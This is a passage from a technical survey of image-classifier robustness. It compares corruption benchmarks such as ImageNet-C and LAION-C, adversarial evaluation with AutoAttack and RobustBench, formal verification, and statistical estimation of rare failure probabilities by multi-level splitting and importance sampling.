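*Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, a later paper by the same researchers (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020), supports this reading. A form of adversarial training on a 100-class subset of ImageNet made ResNet-50 much more robust to noise and blur, but lowered its score for fog from 0.48 to 0.15. The researchers then combined this training with mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. The combination raised the scores for all 19 kinds of everyday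 damage and all five attacks they tried, and slightly raised clean accuracy. The score against PGD reached only 0.08, so the success is modest, but it shows that one training method can improve both kinds of robustness.

The 2020 paper also includes a warning that an untrained network guessing at random gets a perfect robustness score of 1, because it is equally bad on clean and altered images. The score is therefore only useful for comparing networks with similar clean accuracy.

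Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and its adversarial version, also shows that a network can improve on one kind of robustness while remaining weak on the other. Other researchers had already broken this defence with stronger attacks, but *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) found that it made a network steadier under ordinary changes. In short sequences where an image gradually tilts, brightens or blurs, the predicted class changed from one frame to the next 41% less often with the defence. It took both kinds of test to reveal this benefit and the defence's weakness to attacks.

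### A separate test for everyday damage

If neither score can replace the other, a model needs both an attack search and a test of its accuracy on damaged images. For the second, most researchers have used ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet's validation images. It has 15 kinds of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light), impulse noise (from faulty pixel values)
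- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. They supplied four extra corruptions for tuning a method.

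Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compare every network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If err(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [err(1, c) + … + err(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

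*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's average error rate on images with Gaussian noise as 88.6% over the five severities. ResNet-50 gets about 71% wrong, so ResNet-50's corruption error for Gaussian noise is 71 / 88.6, or 80%. Its corruption errors for the other corruptions range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, and its mCE is 76.7%.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. AlexNet gets only 56.5% of images wrong when the brightness changes, so one extra percentage point of error there adds about 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one under Gaussian noise.

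A network can also lower its mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error rate first. Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error rate by about 47 percentage points, from 23.9% to 71%, and AlexNet's by about 45, from 43.5% to 88.6%. The ratio of these increases, the relative corruption error, is about 104%, so by this measure ResNet-50 is slightly less robust to noise than AlexNet. Over all 15 corruptions, its relative score is 105%. The two versions can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a newer network is more robust.

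The mCE also depends on the mix of corruptions. Seven of the 15 are noise or blur, while rotation, translation and covered areas are missing, as Laugros and colleagues complained in 2019. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) adds that when robustness to one corruption is correlated with robustness to another, including both affects the quality of the overall estimate. The mix matters for comparisons with adversarial robustness because adversarial training helps most with noise and blur.

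Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some JPEG damage. Ford and colleagues found that the published files were significantly harder to classify than images with the same corruptions applied in memory, without the extra compression. For this reason, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, treat the two versions as separate tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) also reports results for both, which sometimes differ significantly. The smaller CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its files are uncompressed.

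Scores from the ImageNet-C files are therefore not comparable with scores from freshly generated noise, even at the same nominal severity. The compressed files are particularly unsuitable for the half-space formula, which needs Gaussian noise with a known σ.

### When the damage is no longer unfamiliar

When networks trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, ImageNet-C tested them on unfamiliar damage. Many newer models train on huge collections of web images, which include many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good ImageNet-C score may now mean only that a model has seen this kind of damage in training.

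They give three pieces of evidence. First, they searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar damage. Second, the models they tested did well on ImageNet-C, averaging close to 60% accuracy or higher at every severity. Third, they calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections after a neural network has turned each image into a list of features. The distance from LAION was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to their own new test set, LAION-C.

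LAION-C replaces realistic damage with six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the image
- glitched: horizontal strips and colour channels shift out of place
- vertical lines: bent line segments replace the image
- geometric shapes: overlapping circles, squares and stars cover it
- stickers: patches from other images cover it
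- luminance checkerboard: the brightness changes from square to square

LAION-C again has five levels of intensity. The task is to choose between 16 broad classes, which makes it practical to test people too. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and found much larger differences between them than on ImageNet-C. Among nine models trained on LAION images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common tests of this kind.

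A distortion can also make a test hard by destroying the information needed for the right answer. To rule this out, Li and colleagues trained one large model on images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics, from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on stickers. So most of the images still contain enough information, although the stickers may make some impossible to classify.

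The search results are good evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are familiar to web-trained models. The low accuracy on LAION-C is weaker evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues chose the intensities so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than chance at the highest level, so the test would have been difficult even if the distortions were familiar. The feature distances don't have this problem, but they don't measure how much of a model's ImageNet-C score comes from familiarity.

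Familiarity can't explain all the progress either. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitched images and vertical lines. They did far better than that person on the other three distortions, which the models had probably never seen in training. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models at recognising distorted images.

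The argument also applies to Gaussian noise. A web-trained model may do well in noise partly because its training data included noisy photographs, which amounts to accidental noise augmentation. Laugros and colleagues' network for everyday damage was trained on data that included Gaussian noise, but became no more robust to attacks. If web-trained models behave the same way, their noise scores could improve without any gain in adversarial robustness. LAION-C includes no attacks, so it can't show whether this happens.

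LAION-C will go out of date in the same way if its distortions end up in training data. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on it except for analysis.

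## The view that only a search for the worst case counts

Tests such as ImageNet-C and LAION-C measure accuracy on images corrupted in ways chosen in advance, but an attacker can search for the one change that works. Security researchers don't care how many other changes would fail. They count a network as robust on an image only if no change within the budget causes an error, and they test this by searching as hard as they can for one that does.

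The CIFAR-10 aeroplane from Sutton and colleagues' experiments shows why making errors rare doesn't protect a network from an attacker. An error rate of 0.2% in noise might be acceptable for a camera with a noisy sensor. But an attacker who knows the network doesn't have to guess, and a single gradient computation was enough to find a much smaller change that caused an error. Even an error rate of one in a billion, which would protect the camera almost completely, wouldn't stop the attacker as long as the gradient still led to an error.

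### What a failed attack proves

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point as a matter of logic, since a search that finds nothing doesn't justify a claim about every point within the budget.

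This is why robust accuracy is only an upper bound. For any attack,

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images with an error that the attack missed

Comparing two defences by measured robust accuracy is fair only if the attack misses about as many errors on one as on the other.

### How gradient masking misled early defences

Gradient masking makes the missed share large. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but offered no proof. Seven of the defences owed their apparent robustness to what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, where the design of the defence itself deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. This happened in three ways:

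- shattered gradients: the defence includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding the pixel values
- stochastic gradients: the defence alters the image or the network at random, so one gradient is a poor guide to the next run
- vanishing or exploding gradients: the defence passes the image through a network many times in a row, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous

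An attacker can get around each of these. If a preprocessing step barely changes the image, its slope is roughly 1, so the attacker can run the step normally but leave it out when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence runs a long loop, the attacker rewrites the search in terms of another variable so that the gradient doesn't pass through the loop. With these methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when tested without any adversarial training that their inventors had added. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training.

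Masking can also arise by accident. A network turns its scores z into probabilities, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ), and the usual loss is −log p for the true class y. The gradient of this loss is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes

Suppose the true class's score is at least 110 higher than every other class's. The other probabilities are then at most about 10⁻⁴⁸, too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use. The computer rounds them to zero and p_y to one, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores of an ordinary network by a large constant is enough to produce this effect. The network's predictions and error set stay the same, but it now appears to resist PGD.

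In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every input value, and PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before the attack made PGD work much better.

Athalye and colleagues advise evaluators to be suspicious if one large step works better than many small ones, if attacks that don't use gradients beat those that do, or if a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. An unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to zero. They also suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget, because random sampling shouldn't find errors where a gradient attack finds none. Noise is therefore useful even in this view, as a check on the attack.

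However, passing these checks doesn't rule out masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Researchers also don't always run the checks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a recent defence whose original evaluation was untrustworthy because of masking, and finds that two existing tests would have given strong evidence of the problem. One was to plot the loss around an image. The plot was full of spikes, and became much smoother when the evaluators switched off the defence's randomness.

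### AutoAttack

Before 2020, the people who proposed a defence usually also chose the attack, its step size and its number of steps. Even careful researchers could choose badly, and their scores weren't comparable with anyone else's. Croce and Hein replaced these choices with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network:

- **APGD with the usual loss.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. The first step is twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.
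- **APGD with a targeted loss.** This version uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack. It looks for the smallest change that causes an error, by treating the boundary as locally flat and moving toward it. It also tries nine target classes.
- **Square Attack.** This is a random search that uses only the network's scores and no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

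The scale-free loss in its basic, untargeted form is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same and the trick described above no longer works.

The gradient attacks take 100 steps per run, or 1,900 steps per image in total. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The results for four CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of about 8/255, show why one attack isn't enough:

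| Accuracy (%) | Mądry and colleagues' network | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.1 | 81.3 | 93.5 | 79.3 |
| APGD, usual loss | 44.8 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 40.0 |
| APGD, targeted loss | 44.3 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| FAB | 44.8 | 40.7 | 0.0 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 48.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 44.0 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Figure in the original paper | 47.0 | 43.2 | 31.4 | 52.4 |

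Defence 1 is the network with the vanishing gradient. On Defence 3, FAB found no errors, while random search found errors that both gradient-based versions of APGD missed. On the adversarially trained network, the results of the three gradient attacks differ by at most half a point, which suggests that its gradients are useful.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks in this way, not counting randomised defences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluators had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. A fixed procedure that needs no expertise did better than almost every hand-made evaluation, which is a good reason to make it the standard. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test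 and don't claim that it finds every error.

### RobustBench and the current scores

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. They restrict which models may enter, to keep out defences that only disable gradient attacks. A network must have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude most of the tricks that Athalye and colleagues had exposed. Because people may still tune a defence to survive AutoAttack specifically, they also accept results from attacks that outsiders design for a particular model.

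The budget is 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the scores of all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench categories and compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary networks. CIFAR-100, in the third row, has images like CIFAR-10's, sorted into 100 classes.

| Test and budget | Models | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Average loss of clean accuracy, same architecture |
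|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | 98 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, l∞, 8/255 | 38 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | 30 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

This is a lot of progress since Croce and Hein's tests in 2020, when the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 reached 59.5% and the only ImageNet model they tested at 4/255 reached 27.6%. The leaderboard has slowed down, though, and its newest model dates from 2024.

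The last column covers only the 90 of 186 models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture. The comparisons are still rough, because the accuracies of the ordinary networks come from published papers with different training recipes. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the l∞ category also used extra training data, which probably hides some of the accuracy lost to robust training.

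On clean images, the most robust model is less accurate than the best ordinary model of any kind, by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points on ImageNet. Whether its robustness is worth that loss depends on how often attacks happen. If the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers supply more than about 7% of the images on CIFAR-10, or 16% on ImageNet. But a mistake that an attacker wants may do far more harm than an ordinary one, and in that case the robust model would be worth using even if attacks were much rarer.

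Further searching has lowered the top scores only slightly. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran 17 attacks on ten leading CIFAR-10 models and counted an image as robust only if all 17 failed. The resulting scores were 0.07 to 0.99 points below AutoAttack's. Most of these attacks are variants of PGD, so they may miss the same adversarial examples, but AutoAttack's scores don't seem far off for this kind of model.

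### One budget or the whole curve

A score at one budget gives a single point on the robustness curve, which plots the true robust accuracy R(ε) = P[d(x, E) > ε] against the budget ε. R(0) is the clean accuracy, and R can only fall as ε grows. The full curve contains the complete distribution of distances to the nearest error.

Minimum-distance attacks such as FAB estimate this curve directly by searching for the smallest successful change to each image. One run gives a distance for each image, and so a score at every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each ε. Researchers often summarise the distances by their median, which is the budget at which R falls to 50%. The mean distance is the area under the curve, if images that the network already gets wrong count as zero. The distance an attack finds is never smaller than the true minimum, so the measured curve lies on or above the true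 one.

Two curves can cross. Here is an invented pair of models, with budgets in l∞:

| Budget ε | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 96% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 80% | 72% |
| 4/255 | 64% | 64% |
| 8/255 | 32% | 48% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 32% |

C is the better choice against an attacker who can change each value by at most 2/255, and D is better at 8/255. A leaderboard with a budget of 4/255 would rank them equal. If the curves are straight lines between these points and D's continues to zero at 20/255, D ranks higher by mean distance, with 8/255 compared with 5.8/255 for C.

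The accuracy curves of real models also cross. One randomised CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 91.0%, higher than the 87.1% of Mądry and colleagues' network. At a budget of 8/255, the defence's accuracy was only 9.9%, while the network's was 44.0%. The ranking reversed somewhere between a budget of zero and 8/255, which you can't tell from the scores at 8/255 alone.

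### From a thousand images to a million

Attacks take so much computing time that many evaluators test only about a thousand images. If N images are drawn at random and the measured robust accuracy is R, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(R(1 − R) / N)

When R is near one half, the margin is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images, 1.0 for 10,000 and 0.1 for a million. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for ImageNet, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses 1,024. This margin covers only the choice of images, not the errors that the attack misses.

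The same network can score differently in different evaluations. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report an AutoAttack accuracy of 62.3% on 1,000 ImageNet images for the Swin-L network from RobustBench. Xie and colleagues measured 57.3% with the same attack and budget. Sampling error is usually too small to fully explain a five-point gap, so the two groups probably also prepared the images differently. ConvNeXt-L scored 60.1% and 56.4%, below Swin-L in both evaluations. Testing all models on the same images helps rank them, because an unusually easy sample raises every score.

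Xie and colleagues wanted to test a million images, for which they estimated that AutoAttack would need several months. They therefore designed a faster attack, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). It is a form of PGD that maximises

L = p_max − p_y

where p_y is the probability of the true class and p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. L becomes positive exactly when the network makes a mistake. In the first 25 of 100 steps, the attack only lowers p_y, and it then works on the whole difference. Within each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks smoothly toward zero. On 29 leading models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, PMA's robust accuracy was never more than 0.4 points above AutoAttack's. In a timing test on one model, it took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328.

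Xie and colleagues started from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned web pictures. They removed pictures without content, such as random icons, as well as placeholders for missing images, and then used a statistical filter to discard outliers. The remaining million images form CC1M. These images have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues measured relative robustness, the share of images for which the attack fails to change the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right.

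For the top five ImageNet models, relative robustness fell from above 59% on ImageNet's test images to below 19% on CC1M, and their ranking changed. Xie and colleagues conclude that small evaluations miss a large weakness. But the number of images can't explain the drop, because a larger sample makes an estimate more precise without systematically lowering it. Their own results confirm this, since AutoAttack gave scores between 16.3% and 17.6% on only 10,000 random images from CC1M.

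The images themselves must be responsible. Many web pictures show scenes that fit none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or several of them. A network has to pick a class anyway, often with little confidence, so a small change can switch its answer. A switch from one wrong label to another also counts as a failure. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two collections. The result is still a useful warning that adversarial robustness on ImageNet may not carry over to other pictures, but that doesn't make it the true score and the usual one a poor estimate.

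The million images help to rank models with close scores. At a score of 17%, the margin of error is 0.7 points for 10,000 images and less than 0.1 for a million. The five models were within 1.3 points of each other on the smaller sample, so much of their order there could be chance. But the choice of attack mattered more than the number of images. On CC1M, ordinary PGD overstated the scores by 3.6 to 11.9 points compared with PMA.

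### Objections to fixed budgets and worst cases

Critics object that the budgets are arbitrary. 8/255 is not a special threshold, and a barely noticeable rotation can change many pixel values by far more. Protection in one norm also doesn't guarantee protection in another. Athalye and colleagues note, for example, that training only on l∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other measures of distance.

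Reznik and colleagues add that resisting small changes doesn't make a network categorize images as people do. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers and generated 1,008 images on which two of them confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on its own images. The average had to be about half, since one of the two was wrong whenever they disagreed, but none of the four did clearly better than the others. A better test used 17 other robust models, which agreed with people 67% of the time on the same images, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

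Those who defend fixed budgets can accept all of this, because they claim only that resistance to small changes is necessary for robustness. Athalye and colleagues argue that two images a small l2 or l∞ distance apart look identical, so a network that classifies them differently has failed by any reasonable standard. A shared budget also makes results comparable, and RobustBench has separate categories for l2 changes and common corruptions. These are convincing reasons to use the test as a minimum requirement, but they don't justify ranking models by one budget alone.

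Another objection is that the worst case may be unrepresentative. Rossolini found that nearby errors lie in very few directions, as did Sutton and colleagues, so a network might run for years without one occurring by chance. The reply is that attackers don't rely on chance, and they don't always need the network's weights. On Mądry and colleagues' network, Square Attack lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 53.1% using only the scores, which is about four fifths of the drop that all of AutoAttack achieved. It needed up to 5,000 queries per image, though, and a company could limit queries or hide the scores. The reply is also much weaker for a system that faces no attacker and only has to cope with bad weather and worn lenses.

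### Proof from below

Formal verification supplies the bound that attacks can't. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier has proved that the network is correct everywhere within the budget. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The two bounds are sometimes close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that had been trained to make proofs easier. At an l∞ budget of 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.3% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 94.0%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.7 points.

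The leading verifiers compute a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit in the network over all permitted changes to the image. If the bounds guarantee that the true class's score stays above all the others, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU unit, treats its "on" and "off" states as separate cases, and computes tighter bounds for each.

In the 2026 verification competition, the best certified accuracy that Ladner and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 35.5%, for a small convolutional network with a clean accuracy of 57.2%. Only 1.3% of the checks timed out, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. For the network with the most timeouts, a wider one tested at 2/255, the true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

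These networks are far less accurate than the leaders on RobustBench, and verifying a larger network of a different type is much harder. Many of the best image models are vision transformers, but the ones in the competition have only two or three layers, and the budget is only 1/255. Some of the checks on its 138-million-parameter ImageNet network let the attacker change only one pixel. So there is still no practical way to verify the best RobustBench scores exactly.

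Large models can have guarantees if their designers plan for them. A network's structure can ensure that the true class's lead over every other class shrinks by no more than K per unit of distance. If the lead on an image is m, no error can be closer than m/K, and one run of the network is enough to calculate that distance. *LipNeXt*, a 2026 conference paper that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites, extends this approach to models with a billion parameters. The approach doesn't help with existing networks that lack such a structure. For those, randomised smoothing can build a new classifier with a guarantee by taking a vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of each image.

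## The view that the probability of failure is what to measure

A camera on a factory machine is exposed to dust, vibration and poor light, but usually nobody is trying to fool it. The engineer who approves the machine cares more about how often errors happen in normal use than about an error that only a deliberate search would find. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed measuring the probability that a random perturbation makes a network fail.

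They give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. It will almost certainly make some mistakes and will probably be too large to verify. If a search finds an error, the manufacturer learns only that the network isn't perfect. To decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, the manufacturer needs to know how common the errors are.

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, point out that European machinery law already requires a risk assessment that combines the probability of a hazardous event with its severity. Their work leaves out attacks, which they consider mainly a security concern. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, adds that the right unit for measuring failure depends on the system. For the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, it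 is the probability of failure each time the system has to act, while for flight control software, which runs continuously, it is the number of failures per unit of time.

The acceptable probability also depends on how often the classifier runs. A camera that classifies ten images a second and gets one in a million wrong makes a mistake about every 28 hours.

### Two ways to score a test set

For an image x with true class y, probabilistic robustness is

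PR(x) = P[f(x + δ) = y] = 1 − μ(x)

where f is the classifier and δ is a random perturbation from a stated distribution, usually one that stays within a distance ε. The simplest score for a whole test set is the average of PR(x) over its images.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a thresholded score instead. An image counts as robust if its failure probability is at most ρ:

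ProbAcc(ρ) = share of test images with μ(x) ≤ ρ

The two scores can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier fails on 0.5% of the noisy copies of every image, while another always fails on one image in a hundred and never on the rest. The first has the higher average score, 99.5% compared with 99%. But with ρ = 0.1%, the first has a thresholded score of 0% and the second has 99%.

The same thing happened with two CIFAR-10 networks that Robey and colleagues tested, using uniform noise of up to 8/255 in each value:

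| Network | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy in noise | ProbAcc, ρ = 10% | ρ = 5% | ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.4% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 84.2% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.3% |

The ordinary network is ahead by seven points on average but behind by three at ρ = 1%. On many images it fails a few percent of the time, which hardly lowers its average.

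Most of the ordinary network's lead on the average score comes from its higher clean accuracy. Robey and colleagues divide by all test images, whereas Zhang and colleagues count only images that the network gets right without noise, because they don't consider a stable wrong answer to be robust. Dividing the figures in the table by clean accuracy roughly converts them to Zhang and colleagues' convention. The averages become 97% for the ordinary network and almost 100% for the adversarially trained one, which then leads on every score. Zhang and colleagues' convention is better for isolating the effect of noise, but Robey and colleagues' makes more sense for a safety assessment, since a mistake on a clean image can do just as much harm as one on a noisy image.

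The thresholded score also needs more samples per image than the average does. Robey and colleagues drew 100 perturbations of each image to estimate the average. With 100 draws, an image whose true failure rate is 3% would pass a 1% threshold about one time in five.

### Why rare failures are expensive to count

With N random draws, the relative error of an estimated failure probability μ is about 1/√(μN). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100/μ draws, or 100 million if μ is one in a million. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule for engineering models, where estimating a probability of 10^−r takes 10^(r+2) samples.

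Showing only that the probability is below one in a million takes fewer draws, since about three million without a failure are enough for 95% confidence. But if failures do occur, the engineer usually wants to know how often.

Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for five million draws on a network with two million parameters. At that speed, 100 million draws per image would take 20 hours for one image and 23 years for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

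### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues reduce this cost with multi-level splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. The method dates from 1951, when Kahn and Harris used it to estimate particle transmission. It needs a number that shows how close each noisy copy is to an error. For a classifier, this can be

s = highest score of any wrong class − score of the true class

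The network is right when s is negative and wrong when s reaches zero. Suppose that the failure probability is one in a million and the noise is uniform:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the image and compute s for each. Probably none of them is an error.
2. Find the value of s that the top tenth of the copies reach. This is the first level, and a random copy has a probability of about one tenth of reaching it.
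3. Throw away the other 9,000 copies, and duplicate the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy in many small random steps. Reject any step that leaves the permitted noise region or takes s back below the level. The duplicates drift apart, and the result is a fresh sample of noise that reaches the first level.
5. Set the next level at the value that the top tenth of these new copies reach, and repeat steps 3 and 4.
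6. Stop when the level reaches zero. In this example it happens at the sixth level, so the estimate is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a million.

On an image with no errors, the level would never reach zero. The algorithm therefore stops and returns a probability of zero once the running product falls below a chosen floor.

If the copies at each level were independent, each of the six fractions would add 9/N to the squared relative error, so an overall error of 10% would require N = 5,400 copies. Every small step requires a run of the network. With 250 steps per copy between levels, the total is about 7 million runs, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. With 2,000 steps, the most that Webb and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, the total is 54 million, about half as many as plain sampling. The method reduces the number of runs far more when failures are rarer. For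 a failure probability of one in a trillion, plain sampling requires 100 trillion runs, while splitting requires twelve levels and, with 250 steps, about 30 million runs.

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that a failure was possible in 172 of 500 cases and impossible in the other 328. Splitting gave the right answer in all 500 cases, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took about three minutes to draw ten billion samples and missed the eight rarest failures.

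They then estimated failure probabilities for individual images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The results agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to check. This is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for moderately rare failures, but the smallest estimates could not be checked this way. On the network with two million parameters, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes with only 300 copies. Testing 10,000 images at that speed would take about 5 to 15 weeks.

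The probability of failure can also be measured where a certificate is impractical to compute. In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network as it was trained to be provably robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Failures under noise of up to 0.2 became rarer, but failures under noise of up to 0.3 became more common after about 20 passes through the training data. The certification method needed too much memory to run at 0.2 or 0.3.

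Splitting has two main weaknesses. The estimate can be biased if the small steps don't spread the copies out enough, and Webb and colleagues found that rarer failures needed more steps. Also, a result of zero doesn't prove that no errors exist, though a result above zero means the algorithm has found some.

### Faster estimators

Zhao's survey lists 15 papers that estimate this kind of robustness. Two of them speed up the search for rare failures. A 2021 method discards only the lowest-scoring copy at each step, instead of nine tenths of the copies, and a 2023 method uses the network's gradient to choose better moves. Zhao complains that there is no standard benchmark for comparing estimators, so it is hard to know which is best.

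Several methods from 2025 and 2026 build on importance sampling. Instead of drawing perturbations from the real distribution p, importance sampling draws them from another distribution q that produces more failures. It then corrects for this by giving each failure the weight p/q:

μ ≈ (1/N) Σ 1[xᵢ is an error] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The difficulty is choosing q without knowing where the failures are. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) chooses it using a fast model that approximates the slow one. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with a series of levels, much as in splitting. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) looks for rare mistakes by language models. It moves q toward the failures found in each round, but mixes in some of the original distribution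 so that no weight becomes too large.

None of these methods was designed for noisy images, and they may not transfer easily, for two reasons. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it works poorly with many inputs. If the noise in each value is independent, a sample's weight is a product of one ratio per value, so small mismatches multiply across all 3,072 values. The sampler can also miss some failures. In a two-dimensional example with three failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that an existing method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. Missing a region makes a system look safer than it is, and in thousands of dimensions there are many more regions that could be missed.

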